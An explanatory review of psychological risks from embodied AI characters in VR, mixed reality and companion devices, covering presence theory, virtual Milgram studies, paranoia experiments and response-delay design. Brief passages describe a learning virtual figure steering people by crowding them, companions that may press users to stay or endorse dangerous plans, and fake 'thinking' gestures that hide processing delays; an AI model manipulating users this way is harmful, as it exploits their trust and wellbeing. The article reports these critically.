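# Psychological risks of AI characters in immersive and embodied environments

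## What embodied AI characters are and what evidence exists about them

An AI character is a persona that a generative AI model plays, with a name, a personality and often a voice. It is embodied when it also has a visible or physical body, such as an animated figure on a screen or in a virtual reality (VR) headset, a toy or a robot. Companies offer these characters as guides and shopkeepers in games, as desk assistants, and as AI companions, which are meant for an ongoing personal relationship such as friendship or romance. The psychological risks under discussion include fright, a passing sense that the world is unreal, emotional dependence, and grief when a company changes or withdraws a character. Most of the concern is about children and psychologically vulnerable adults. Few studies have tested embodied AI characters directly, so most evidence about these risks comes from related fields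 of research.

### How an embodied character works

An AI character's words come from a large language model, a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to produce language resembling human speech. A developer writes the character's persona before anyone talks to it. UploadVR's *Horizon Worlds Creators Can Now Add Scriptable Conversational AI NPCs* (2025) describes how this works in Horizon Worlds, Meta's platform of user-built virtual worlds. (An NPC, or non-player character, is a character that software controls.) The creator of a world fills in a name, a backstory, instructions and guardrails, then picks one of several dozen synthetic voices and adjusts its speed and pitch. When a player speaks, Meta's Llama 4 model composes a reply and the synthetic voice reads it out. Short scripts send the model information about the surroundings, such as that a door has opened or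 the player has picked something up. Creators can also supply a motive. If a script signals that a laser blast has pierced the character's armour, the character may groan and offer to stay behind and hold off the enemy.

A character can be partly scripted and partly generated. In *Meet the Newest GenAI Tools*, Meta tells creators that they can combine fixed lines with generated ones and use the same voices for both. At launch in September 2025, Meta restricted generated conversation to adults in the United States, with fixed lines as the fallback for everyone else. The same character could therefore generate replies to an adult in the United States while using only fixed lines with a 15-year-old.

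A character's movement is a separate layer from its speech, and it can be driven by very little information. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) describes Deskmate, a program that adds an animated avatar to a commercial voice service such as ChatGPT. Deskmate receives only the sound that the service plays. It measures loudness in the range of the human voice, along with peaks and sudden changes, and converts these measurements into mouth shapes and facial expressions. It has no transcript and does not recognise individual speech sounds, so the face can appear to express something when the software is only following the volume. Other systems match gestures and expressions to the content of the conversation. Robots use motors instead of on-screen animation.

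Memory and sensors supply the remaining context. A system with memory stores facts from earlier conversations and gives them to the model later, so a character can ask on Thursday about Monday's exam. Razer, a gaming hardware maker, is developing AVA, a desktop companion with a camera, a microphone, access to whatever is on the PC's screen and a long-term memory that carries over to the user's phone. Such sensors pick up more than the user intends. Meta warns on a help page that voice interactions with its NPCs include background sounds and speech the user accidentally directs at them.

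### The forms, and where the products stand in late 2026

The simplest AI characters are text chatbots. On Character.AI, users type to chatbots that imitate particular personas, some of them created by other users. The service had more than 20 million monthly users in August 2025, according to Boerma's *In a lonely world, widespread AI chatbots and 'companions' pose unique psychological risks*.

In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Live, a voice system that handles incoming and outgoing sound at the same time so that it can cope with interruptions and a listener's small "mm-hm" noises. It indicates how close a persona's voice can now come to ordinary talk, though GPT-Live is not itself a character.

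A screen avatar adds a face and a body to the voice. The best-known example is Ani, an anime-style woman that xAI added to its Grok app in July 2025 together with Rudy, a foul-mouthed red panda. Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* (2025) reported that the feature was for paying subscribers, while Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature* described it as free in the iPhone app. It is unclear whether Ani is still available. In November 2026, the app's developer, now listed as SpaceXSI, advertised voice conversation and image and video generation on the App Store page but did not mention companions. An undated user review on the same page praises Ani's moving, talking 3D figure.

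Mixed reality means virtual objects or figures that appear to stand in the user's real surroundings. Razer's AVA, announced in its desktop form in January 2026, comes close to this with a 5.5-inch figure that seems to stand on the desk. The trade uses the word "hologram" loosely for such devices. Barr (2026), in *MSI's Chatty AI Hologram Talked My Ear Off at Computex*, found that a rival device from the computer maker MSI uses mirrors and projectors in a glass cylinder, and that its 3D effect works only from directly in front. Such a figure stays in one place, whereas a figure in mixed reality glasses could cross the room or sit on the sofa. AVA is not yet on sale. Razer is running a limited beta test and expects to open early access in early 2027, though an older entry on its product page still gives the second half of 2026. Ang (2026), in *Razer's CEO says AI brings 'a new renaissance'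 to gaming*, tried the device in Singapore with Sumi, one of its personas, which has a scripted past as an illustrator from Tokyo with a calico cat and used Grok to generate its replies.

In a headset, the character and the user share an immersive environment, which surrounds the user and responds to head and body movement. Meta built its NPCs for headsets as well as phones. One of them, Fin, keeps a shop in a fishing game. In March 2026 Meta announced that Horizon Worlds, the platform these characters run on, would lose headset support on 15 June, but it partly reversed the decision within days. Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, said that the headset version would get no new games but that people could keep using the existing ones "for the foreseeable future", as the newsletter Lowpass reported. Creators lost the ability to build, publish or update headset worlds on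 15 June, according to Sutrich, in *Horizon Worlds is officially dead on VR*. Luna (2026), in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR*, adds that only worlds on Meta's newer engine were to lose headset access, and that Horizon Worlds is largely moving to a separate phone app, Horizon Create. Horizon Worlds therefore still runs on headsets, but only as a fixed collection of older worlds. It is unclear whether the AI characters in those worlds still respond to headset users. Other studios have also made AI characters for VR. AstroBeam, for example, built its game *Stellar Cafe* around talking aloud to robots.

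Toys and robots have bodies that the user can touch. An AI toy is a plush or plastic figure with a microphone, a speaker and a wireless link to a language model. Companies such as Curio and FoloToy have put them on the market, and researchers have begun to test them with young children. People had strong feelings about machines with bodies before generative AI. Hamada and Gu recount that Buddhist temples in Japan have held memorial services since January 2015 for AIBO robot dogs that can no longer be repaired. The head priest of one temple has performed the rites for nearly 900 of them.

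### Presence, attachment and dependence

Researchers use several easily confused terms for what happens between a person and such a character. *Presence* is the feeling of being in a virtual place and of its events really happening, even though one knows they are not. Someone with a strong sense of presence backs away from a virtual cliff while knowing that the floor is flat. *Social presence* is the feeling of being with another social being, and it doesn't require a headset. For example, when Razer's staff prompted Sumi to judge the Fortune reporter's clothes, Ang fidgeted, felt relieved at the favourable verdict and sheepishly thanked the figure.

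Both of these can pass within seconds. *Attachment* takes longer to form. It is a bond in which a person seeks closeness and comfort from a particular figure and feels distress at separation. A *parasocial relationship* is a lasting one-sided bond with a media figure or fictional character, such as a viewer's affection for a newsreader. The term fits AI companions awkwardly because they respond to the user.

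*Emotional dependence* is reliance on an AI character to manage one's feelings that is hard to control or that crowds out other support. It is not a clinical diagnosis. It differs from attachment, and the difference matters when judging harm because people form attachments throughout life, mostly to their benefit. A user may be fond of a companion and talk to it every evening without depending on it, so evidence of attachment or many hours of use is not enough to show dependence.

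### Three bodies of evidence and one missing combination

Few studies deal directly with embodied AI characters, and most of them don't focus on psychological risk. Özkaya, Berrezueta-Guzman and Wagner (2025), in *How LLMs are Shaping the Future of Virtual Reality*, searched five databases for work on language models in VR games and kept 62 of the 528 records they found. They widened their criteria to include studies of ordinary games and VR simulations because so few papers dealt with their exact subject. They sorted the papers under nine headings, including storytelling, personalisation, computing costs and immersion, but none for psychological harm to the player. The heading for ethics and safety covers content moderation, bias and privacy.

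That leaves three older or larger bodies of research, each of which lacks something that an embodied AI companion has.

| Evidence | Body | Replies | Length of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with virtual characters in VR | Yes, often life-size | Mostly from a script | Usually one short session |
| Research on bonds with media figures | Visible on a screen or page, never in the room | None | Months or years |
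| Studies of text and voice companions | Mostly absent, or the same for all users | Free conversation | Weeks to years |

In a typical VR experiment, researchers control everything the virtual figure does and record how a volunteer reacts. The best-known example is a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which volunteers became distressed while giving electric shocks to a woman they knew to be unreal. Such a result applies to AI characters only if volunteers are reacting to the figure's body and nearness rather than to a script written to provoke them. The reaction also has to persist with repeated use. By the fiftieth evening in a headset, a user may have stopped noticing the figure, or may care about it so much that the same event affects them more, and a single session cannot show which will happen. Researchers also often screen out volunteers with a psychiatric history,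 for good ethical reasons, and so learn least about the people who cause the most concern. Quick bodily reactions, such as stepping back when a figure comes too close, are the most likely to carry over to AI characters because they depend little on what the figure says.

Research on media figures covers bonds that last for years in ordinary life, which the VR research does not. Its findings apply to AI characters to the extent that the bond depends on features they share with media figures, namely regular contact, a familiar face and voice, and a sense of knowing someone well. They do not apply where the bond depends on a real person's fame, a community of fellow fans or a plot written in advance. People may well grow fonder of a character that answers them than of one that never does, but studies of figures who never answer cannot establish this. Viewers imagine the replies, and an actual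 reply can be duller than the imagined one. Reassuring results need the same caution. Even if most people's bonds with television characters do them no harm, this would not show that bonds with AI characters are harmless, because an AI character can ask the user to stay a little longer or agree with a dangerous plan, which a television character cannot do.

Studies of AI companions come closest to the products themselves. Much of this research concerns the companion app Replika. Hamada and Gu summarise interviews with 18 people who had formed friendships with it, a study that linked attachment to how human the AI seemed and how intensely people used it, and an analysis of 54,861 posts and seven surveys about changes to Replika and ChatGPT. They conclude that relationships with AI can matter psychologically, but that none of this work isolates the effect of a body. Replika shows its users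 an avatar, but the studies do not compare people who see one with people who do not. Applying these findings to embodied characters requires assuming that the conversation and the relationship produce the effect, and that adding a body preserves or strengthens it. It also requires an assumption about cause, because people who agree to an interview about their friendship with an AI have already formed one, and loneliness may have led them to the app as easily as the app made them lonely. Randomised trials avoid that problem. One four-week trial found no significant difference between text and two kinds of voice in their effect on loneliness, which is a reason not to assume that each additional human-like feature increases an AI's influence.

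Even if all these conditions held, the findings could not simply be added together. AIBO's owners mourned a robot that could not hold a conversation, and in 2025 a woman in Okayama reportedly held a wedding ceremony with a bodiless persona she had created on ChatGPT. Either a body or conversation alone can evidently support a strong bond in some people. Only a direct comparison can show whether combining them produces a stronger bond, a similar one, or a weaker one because a clumsy body spoils a good conversation.

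Hamada and Gu designed Deskmate for such comparisons. Participants talk to the same commercial voice service and are randomly assigned to see no avatar, a motionless one, or one whose mouth moves with the sound. Hamada and Gu have not yet evaluated the avatar's effect, and they point out a limit in the design. A person who sees a face may speak differently, perhaps more openly, and the AI then replies differently. The experiment therefore measures the avatar's total effect, including all the changes it causes in the conversation. Researchers cannot correct for those changes afterwards, because the conversation is itself a result of the avatar, and adjusting for it would undo the comparability that random assignment created. To measure the avatar's direct effect, they would have to fix the words in advance, for instance by playing everyone the same recording, which would mean using a scripted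 character as the older VR experiments did.

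## Why people respond to virtual characters as if they were present

Volunteers in virtual reality jump back from a falling cube that they know is an image, and they back away when a virtual stranger walks up to them. Mel Slater offered an influential explanation in *Place illusion and plausibility can lead to realistic behaviour* (2009), which splits presence into two illusions. The *place illusion* is the sensation of being in the place that the headset shows, and the *plausibility illusion* is the sensation that the events there are really happening. Slater argues that when both occur, people respond realistically even though they know the scene isn't real.

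### Place and plausibility

The place illusion arises because perception depends on movement. All our lives, turning the head has changed the view predictably, and bending down has shown what is under the table. A headset that tracks the head and redraws the scene to match follows the same rules, so the brain's simplest interpretation is that the person is where the images are. *A Separate Reality* (2022), in which Slater and colleagues update the theory, concludes that an ordinary screen cannot produce the illusion in this sense, because turning the head brings the real room back into view. Lag or pixels seen up close can break the illusion, but it tends to return once the glitch passes because the conditions that produced it are still in place.

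Plausibility depends on what happens in the scene. The surroundings have to respond to the person, as when a character returns a glance. Some events also have to be directed at the person without prompting, such as a smile from a passer-by. If the scene imitates real life, it has to match what each person knows about the real setting. At a virtual rock concert set in the 1980s, some participants noticed that the drummer was out of time with the music, and one objected that nobody in the audience was smoking. In *Inducing and measuring identity levels in professional rugby players* (2026), professionals found a virtual match less plausible than aspiring professionals did, perhaps because they noticed more mistakes.

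Ordinary realism matters less. People in a virtual treatment for fear of heights accepted a whale swimming between tall buildings without comment, while participants in another study complained that soccer fans would never drink in a bar with that decor. According to *A Separate Reality*, plausibility is also harder to repair than the place illusion, because people lose interest and move on once they realise that a character is unaware of them. This prediction follows from the theory, and few experiments have tested it.

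Plausibility and place illusion can occur separately, which helps in comparing the products now on sale. A companion on a phone screen can seem plausible without any place illusion, much as a caller on a video link seems real but not in the room. In mixed reality, the conditions for plausibility are the same, but the character has to seem present in the user's surroundings, rather than the user in a virtual place. It has to cast shadows on real furniture and disappear from view when it walks behind it.

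### A virtual body and the company of others

Headsets can also give users the illusion of owning a different body. Someone who looks down and sees a life-sized body in place of their own, moving as they move, tends to feel that it is theirs. The effect extends the rubber hand illusion, in which people feel that a fake hand is theirs when an experimenter strokes it in time with their own hidden hand. Mismatches between seen and felt movement weaken the illusion of ownership, and ballet dancers may feel it less because they notice small errors in limb position. Researchers usually ask people whether the body felt like theirs, but they also look for changes in behaviour and attitude. *A Separate Reality* reviews several experiments in which white participants showed less implicit racial bias after spending time in a Black virtual body. When the virtual situation was unpleasant, their bias tended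 to rise.

Users feel that they share a virtual place with a figure when they can walk around it, hear its voice from the right direction, and see it respond and behave as its appearance leads them to expect. Slater calls this feeling copresence, which is close to social presence. In principle, it doesn't matter whether a person or a program controls the figure. Researchers measure copresence with questionnaire items such as whether the user still felt alone in the room. A mismatch between the parts of a character can spoil the feeling. In research reviewed in *Is it the real deal?* (de Borst and de Gelder, 2015), a human face seemed eerier with a synthetic voice than with a human one, and a robot's face seemed eerier with a human voice than with a matching one. De Borst and de Gelder warn against treating reactions to virtual characters as equivalent to reactions to people.

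Experiments on personal space provide evidence beyond people's own reports of what they felt. People stand at different distances from intimates, friends and strangers, and a 2003 experiment found that they keep similar distances from virtual humans. In another experiment, skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with arousal, varied with how close the virtual characters stood. In a 2012 experiment, a program that learned by trial and reward controlled a virtual figure. It learned to move people to a chosen spot by bringing the figure close to them so that they backed away. Unlike a text chatbot, a character with a body can thus influence people through its position.

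Eye contact has a similar effect, and *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* describes three experiments on it. In the first, a virtual string quartet's performance seemed more plausible when the players occasionally looked at the participant. In the second, a scene of refugees waiting on a beach seemed more plausible when the refugees returned the participant's glances. In the third, people preferred a concert crowd that sometimes looked at them to one that ignored them. A plausible crowd can still be unpleasant. In a pilot study of the rock concert, about half of the 20 participants perceived hostile or disturbing behaviour that nobody had programmed, and some women felt that men in the audience were staring at them. People tend to read intentions into neutral characters, and paranoia researchers have used this tendency in their studies.

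### Measuring a feeling

Most studies measure presence by questionnaire. As Parsons, Gaggioli and Riva (2017) point out in *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience*, people usually fill these in afterwards, so the answers depend on memory. A questionnaire may also create the feeling it asks about. Slater once asked people how "colourful" their previous day had been, a concept invented for the purpose, and their answers still correlated with their answers to other questions. Low scores can be just as hard to interpret. When Slater's team staged a fire in a virtual bar with the best graphics they had ever used, participants gave some of the lowest presence scores the team had seen. It turned out that one character's repetitive movements had made the scene less plausible, and participants could register this only by marking down presence as a whole.

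Bodily measures don't depend on how a question is worded. For example, heart rate rises in people who stand at the edge of a virtual drop. But the method works only when a scene is expected to excite or frighten. A quiet conversation with a virtual companion might not change the user's heart rate, even if the user strongly feels they have company. Bodily measures are therefore better suited to studying fright than to studying the slower risks of attachment and dependence.

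Two other methods try to avoid ratings. One counts breaks in presence, the moments when the illusion fails, but participants may forget to report these or report them because they feel they should. In the other, participants experience a scene at its best, then start again from a degraded version and improve one feature at a time until the original feeling returns. Their choices show which features matter but not why. *A Separate Reality* recommends combining methods and gives an example in which two of them agreed. Virtual patients pressed doctors for unnecessary antibiotics, and the doctors who reported more presence were less likely to prescribe them. This agreement suggests that the scales capture something real, but it doesn't show that they measure it precisely.

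### The virtual Milgram experiment

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the stranger was Milgram's accomplice, but in one version 65 per cent of the 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts despite screams. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) restaged the experiment in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, with a victim whom all the participants knew to be virtual. They were less interested in obedience than in whether people would treat her as real.

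Participants wore 3D glasses and sat at a desk with a shock machine, in a small room whose walls were projection screens. Through a window they saw the Learner, a virtual woman of about 30 with a voice recorded by an actor. On each of 32 trials, they read out a cue word and four possible answers. She failed on 20 trials, and each failure called for a shock one step stronger than the last. For 23 participants, she remained visible and audible. She showed growing discomfort, said she wanted to stop and told them not to listen to the experimenter. At the second-to-last shock, her head slumped forward and she stopped responding. The other 11 participants saw and heard her only during a few seconds of introductions. Then a partition closed, and her answers arrived as text, with no protests.

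All 11 people in the text group gave the virtual woman all 20 shocks. Six of the 23 who could see her stopped early. Three of them refused only the final shock, after she had apparently lost consciousness, and the other three stopped after 18, 16 and 9 shocks. When asked later whether they had wanted to stop, 12 of the 23 said yes, compared with one of the 11 in the text group.

The physical measurements showed the same pattern. Skin conductance around each shock was higher in the group that saw her, and the difference appeared later in the session, as her distress grew. That group's average heart rate rose from 70 beats per minute at rest to 74 early in the task and 78 near the end. In the text group, it rose from 78 to 82 and then fell to 79.

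The most telling result may be how long people hesitated, since even people who scream at a horror film don't wait for the victim to reply. When the Learner didn't answer the 28th question, the rules required participants to say "Incorrect" and give a shock. Those who saw her waited a median of 23 seconds, compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Eight of those who saw her read the question out again, and one called "Hello? Hello?" and told the experimenter with apparent concern that the Learner wasn't answering. Nobody in the text group repeated a question.

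The sample was small, and the number of people who quit is the weakest of these results. If six of the 34 would have quit whatever they saw, chance would have placed all six in the larger group about one time in thirteen. The difference in waiting times is much less likely to be due to chance. Five of the 12 who wanted to stop knew Milgram's study well, which could have influenced them. *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality* (2020), a later experiment, gives little support to that explanation, since 16 of the 27 participants who knew of Milgram's work gave more than 15 shocks, compared with 14 of the 33 who did not.

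A more serious limit is that the experiment does not show how much of the participants' distress came from seeing the woman, because the groups differed in two ways. One group saw a woman who protested, while the other read text from a woman who did not. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether written protests, or her voice alone, would have had the same effect.

Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, looked more closely at how people treat the victim while they obey. Forty male students gave shocks to a virtual male student, the Learner, and the researchers recorded how loudly they read each word. Because the correct answer appeared in capitals, which might make people stress it, 20 other men read the same lists in the same virtual room without the Learner. These men read the correct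 word about 4 decibels louder than the rest. Among the men giving shocks, the difference was about 6 decibels in one group and 7 in another, which the researchers had first asked to think about the merits of science. The men giving shocks were apparently trying to give the Learner the answer. They also hesitated longer before the last two shocks than before earlier ones, and six of the 40 quit. The loudness comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited the 20 other men afterwards, and those men were about five years older on average.

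Participants in both experiments knew that the Learner was virtual, and this made a difference. In Milgram's best-known version, 35 per cent of people stopped before the end, compared with 26 and 15 per cent in the two virtual ones, even though the experimenters in the virtual studies pressed people less to continue. Some participants in 2006 said they could go on only by repeatedly reassuring themselves that nothing was really happening. Slater and colleagues explain this by distinguishing explicit from implicit knowledge. Participants know explicitly that nobody is suffering, but everything they see and hear builds up implicit knowledge that their actions are hurting someone. Explicit knowledge weakens the response but doesn't remove it, and people have to make an effort to apply that knowledge.

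That reassurance may work less well with an AI character. The Learner's protests were recordings that would have played for anybody. When an AI companion asks why the user sounds tired, it is responding to what they said, even if the user is sure that no person is there.

### What a language model changes

Slater's theory implies that a language model should make a character more plausible. A scripted character can respond only to events its author foresaw, and it soon runs out of ways to address the user personally. A model can reply to almost anything, and if it has a memory, it can bring up the user's own affairs unprompted. But it can also defy many users' expectations by saying things that don't fit the character, such as when a medieval innkeeper gives sound advice on income tax. Delay is a more common problem. People in conversation typically answer one another within about a quarter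 of a second, while the software has to transcribe the user's speech, compose a reply and turn it into sound.

In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues had people talk freely with nine characters in a virtual shop, hotel and museum, with response delays of 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Delays above 4 seconds made the experience noticeably worse. The wait seemed shorter when the character gestured as if thinking and said something like "Hmm, let's see", while a loading icon with a processing sound had no significant effect.

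*Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026) compared four ways of handling the delay before a virtual character replies. Eighteen people, most of them new to VR, sat in a virtual café with Alex, a character who played their childhood friend. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated his replies, which took about two seconds. During the wait, Alex did nothing special, made a thinking gesture, or said something like "um", or a loading spinner appeared above his head. Each participant experienced all four versions and rated Alex on five-point scales.

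| During the wait | How alive Alex seemed | How humanlike Alex seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking gesture | 4.22 | 3.83 |
| Nothing special | 3.67 | 3.33 |
| Spoken filler | 3.44 | 3.39 |
| Loading spinner | 3.39 | 3.00 |

Gestures scored significantly higher than the spinner on both scales. Arora and colleagues conclude that explicit system-status messages can backfire in VR, because a spinner makes users stop talking to a person and start monitoring a process. One participant said that the icon "took away authenticity from the environment". The results support a narrower conclusion, because although the spinner scored lowest, the study reports no significant difference between showing it and showing nothing. Gestures did not score significantly higher than showing nothing either. With 18 participants, the study could detect only fairly large effects.

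In *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents*, Gonzales, Kalamkar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people to interview virtual job applicants who gave scripted answers after a delay of 2, 4 or 8 seconds. Thinking gestures with an occasional "hmm" during the delay raised scores on three presence scales. Progress bars didn't raise these scores, and they drew people's eyes away from the applicant's face. Two thirds of participants liked the gestures best.

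Arora and colleagues advise designers who want a convincing character to "Hide the System, Reveal the Character." This advice conflicts with disclosure as a safeguard, since following it means removing the reminders that would help users keep the software in mind. A character that scratches its chin while a server composes the reply also gives a false impression of what is happening. The delay itself is likely to matter less as models get faster.

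### Whether the response fades with use

Almost all these experiments lasted about an hour, and many participants were new to VR, so the reactions might be partly due to novelty. Laboratory evidence on repeated exposure is limited but does not suggest that the reactions fade quickly. In *Virtual mortality and near-death experience after a prolonged exposure* (2018), Barberia and colleagues brought participants back to the same virtual island several times and found that they still strongly felt the place illusion, plausibility and ownership of their virtual bodies. Other studies have found that presence stays roughly stable from one session to the next, even as motion sickness wears off.

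Chen, Bellucci and Jacucci (2026), in *Usage Matters*, surveyed 295 users of social VR, where people meet as avatars on platforms such as VRChat. Those who visited more often and stayed longer reported more presence of every kind, including social presence. Years of VR use were not associated with presence by themselves, but long sessions went with a greater increase in presence among veterans than among newcomers. The associations were modest. Frequency, session length, years of use, age and gender together accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in presence.

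The survey cannot show that frequent use increases presence, because people who feel strongly present have more reason to come back. Only 1 per cent of the sample used VR daily, and 78 per cent used it a few times a month or less, so it provides little evidence about people who spend every evening in a headset. Social VR users also interact mostly with other people, who have new things to say each time.

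No study here followed users of a single AI character over months. Slater's theory gives some reason to expect the two parts of presence to change differently over time. The place illusion depends on the headset and should last as long as the tracking works. Plausibility depends on the character. It may weaken as a regular user learns the character's repeated phrases, memory lapses and avoided subjects, or grow if the character remembers enough of the user's life to keep referring to it.

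## How virtual characters cause fear, suspicion and feelings of unreality

Virtual characters can distress people because people respond to them as if they were present. Volunteers have felt threatened by virtual strangers who did nothing to them, and some people have briefly felt that the real world was unreal after taking off a headset. Controlled experiments have tested both reactions. Much less is known about fear that outlasts a session, or about harassment by software-controlled characters.

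### Suspicion of neutral characters

Paranoia is the unjustified belief that other people intend harm. It is hard to study in daily life because other people sometimes do intend harm. The psychologist Daniel Freeman avoided this problem by using VR, where every character can be programmed to behave neutrally, so any hostility that participants perceive should come from the participants themselves. Freeman and colleagues published an experiment in 2008 in which 200 volunteers rode a virtual London Underground train, and 95 of them had persecutory thoughts about the other passengers.

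In *A High-Fidelity Virtual Environment for the Study of Paranoia* (2013), Broome, Zányi and colleagues expected a street in a poor district to arouse more suspicion than a train. They seated 32 students at a virtual copy of a bus stop in Handsworth, Birmingham, for four minutes. People and cars went by, and after a minute and a half a group of young men arrived and stood around until the bus came. Twenty-one of the students reported persecutory thoughts.

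Both teams used a questionnaire with ten statements about persecution, each scored from 1 (no agreement) to 5 (total agreement). A total of 10 therefore means no persecutory thoughts, and any higher total counts as some.

| Total score | Train (200 people) | Street (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (none) | 52.5% | 34.4% |
| 11–15 | 32% | 18.8% |
| 16–25 | 12.5% | 28.1% |
| Above 25 | 3% | 18.8% |

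Most of the 95 people who had suspicious thoughts on the train were only slightly suspicious. Agreeing a little with a single statement was enough to be counted, and 64 of them scored 15 or less. Scores were higher in the street scene, and chance is unlikely to explain that difference. The difference in how many people had any persecutory thoughts is less certain (p = 0.055). Broome and colleagues also compared their own students with Freeman's published figures instead of assigning people at random to the two scenes. The students were about eleven years younger on average and mostly from outside the UK, and they may have been more suspicious to begin with. A group of young men gathering around a bus stop is also less neutral than passengers on a train.

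In *Immersive virtual reality as a novel approach*, Gayer-Anderson, Knowles and colleagues (2024) tested 481 pupils from London schools, aged about 11 to 15, to find out who becomes suspicious. Each pupil followed the same route through a virtual school canteen with 22 virtual schoolchildren and had four short, deliberately ambiguous encounters. Most pupils were not very alarmed. The average score was a little over 9 on a scale from 5 to 25, and 82 per cent reported some positive or neutral thoughts about the characters.

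Pupils who had experienced three or more kinds of interpersonal threat, such as being hit or facing discrimination, scored about 27 per cent higher for suspicion than those who had experienced none. Accidents, illnesses and difficult family circumstances had no clear association with suspicion. Recent bullying was associated with suspicion only among girls, and girls who had been bullied online scored about 23 per cent higher than other girls. Pupils who felt that they were in the canteen were not measurably more suspicious than those who still felt they were in a classroom. This suggests that a character on an ordinary screen could also arouse suspicion, although the study did not test one.

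The pupils reported their experiences in a questionnaire, so the study cannot prove that bullying caused the suspicion. Still, a teenager who has been bullied may see hostility in an AI character's glance or pause that most teenagers would ignore.

### What a moving face changes

The characters in these scenes were designed to be neutral, but small design choices can make a neutral character more or less threatening. *A randomised controlled test in virtual reality* (Wei, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) tested two such choices with 122 adults who scored above a cut-off for persecutory thinking. Each participant spent three minutes in a virtual lift with five virtual people, who moved their bodies naturally and occasionally made eye contact. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see still or moving faces, with neutral or positive expressions. Afterwards, participants rated how suspicious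 they felt of the people in the lift, on a scale from 0 to 600, and answered questions about any positive thoughts they had.

| Faces in the lift | Suspicion (0–600) | Positive thoughts (5–25) |
|---|---|---|
| Still, neutral | 285 | 11.0 |
| Still, positive | 195 | 10.9 |
| Moving, neutral | 145 | 11.3 |
| Moving, positive | 132 | 14.2 |

Facial movement lowered suspicion by about 102 points (95 per cent confidence interval 52 to 153). It accounted for 12.5 per cent of the variation in scores that the other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.125), a fairly large effect for a psychology experiment. Positive expressions lowered suspicion by about 53 points, but the confidence interval ran from almost zero to 106 and partial eta squared was only 0.033. On a second paranoia questionnaire, movement again made a significant difference and expression did not.

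The first lesson for character designers is to make the face move. A fixed smile is a poor substitute, since it did not increase positive thoughts and left suspicion higher, on average, than a neutral face that moved. A cheaply made character can easily end up with a moving body and a still face. In the two groups that saw still faces, people's suspicion in the lift was unrelated to how paranoid they had been beforehand. With about 30 people in each group, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a still face can unsettle people whatever their usual level of suspicion.

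Making virtual characters more realistic does not necessarily solve these problems. In *User Experience and Socioemotional Evaluation of Virtual Therapist Character Types* (2026), Hallmann, Peperkorn and colleagues had 40 people talk to four virtual therapists: a realistic woman, a stylised woman, a cat and a robot. Seven people preferred the realistic woman, fewer than chose any of the others. The four did not differ significantly in how much people trusted them or were willing to tell them.

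By reducing suspicion, an animated, smiling face may spare a paranoid user needless distress, but it could also make users less wary of a character that asks for personal information or tries to sell them something. Wei and colleagues conclude that the right design depends on the character's purpose. Their characters were silent, but an AI character that speaks may ease suspicion by explaining why it is looking at the user, or raise it by making an odd remark.

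### Fear that lasts after the session

Few studies have followed players of VR horror games long enough to learn whether the fear lasts. The closest evidence comes from VR exposure therapy, in which therapists deliberately expose patients to things they fear and check on them months later.

*Implementations of Virtual Reality for Anxiety-Related Disorders* (Oing and Prescott, 2018) reviewed 49 studies, including 16 on specific phobias. Treatment followed much the same course in those 16. The therapist explains the treatment, assesses the fear and arranges frightening situations in order of difficulty. A patient with a fear of heights starts low and moves up, while one with a fear of flying may sit in a parked plane before experiencing take-off. In one trial for agoraphobia, VR worked about as well as exposure to real situations, and both groups were still doing equally well after a year.

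*Facing fears in virtual worlds* reviews VR treatment for young people with social anxiety and related disorders. In the interviews it brings together, participants said that VR exposure felt more realistic than talking about or imagining a situation, and that it made them more anxious. A stronger sense of presence was associated with more anxiety at the time, but it did not significantly affect how their test anxiety or general anxiety changed. Intense fear during VR therefore doesn't necessarily leave people more fearful afterwards.

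This is reassuring about VR itself but less so about horror games, because therapy differs from a game in ways that probably matter. Patients know what is coming and choose to face it. In *Virtual reality in the treatment of severe mental illnesses*, Glenthøj describes how the therapist controls the sights and sounds during a session to keep the exposure manageable for the patient. Therapists also try to continue until the anxiety has begun to fall. A horror game relies on surprise, and a terrified player can pull off the headset when the fear is at its peak. Avoidance helps to maintain phobias, so escaping in this way could in principle strengthen a fear that therapy would have weakened.

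Having a human therapist may matter less than the structure of the treatment. Hallmann and colleagues review research in which automated programs, some with a virtual coach who guides the patient through the exercises, also substantially reduced symptoms. However, people are more likely to drop out of unguided treatment.

The results are also less consistent for trauma than for phobias. In one trial that Oing and Prescott describe, both VR exposure and imagined exposure reduced symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. Patients who had imagined the event kept improving over the next six months, but those who had relived it in VR did not.

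An AI character could frighten players in less predictable ways. A scripted monster does the same thing to every player, so a studio can test it and warn players. A character that generates its own words might bring up a subject that frightens a particular player. In mixed reality, this could happen in the player's own hallway, which remains as a reminder after the device is off.

### Harassment of a user's virtual body

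In social VR, people have sexually harassed or undressed other users' avatars. *Anticipation and prevention of real risks of virtual environments in psychiatry* (Marloth, Deane-Drummond and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that such acts can have severe psychological effects. The illusion of owning a virtual body helps explain these effects, because a user who feels that the avatar's body is their own sees a stranger's full-size hand reach towards them from close up.

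*Virtual emotions and Criminal Law* treats harming users through acts on their avatars as a problem specific to immersive VR. It argues that the law should consider the user's real injury, which may differ from what appears to happen to the avatar. By this test, quiet stalking that leaves a user afraid would matter more than a crude gesture the user barely notices.

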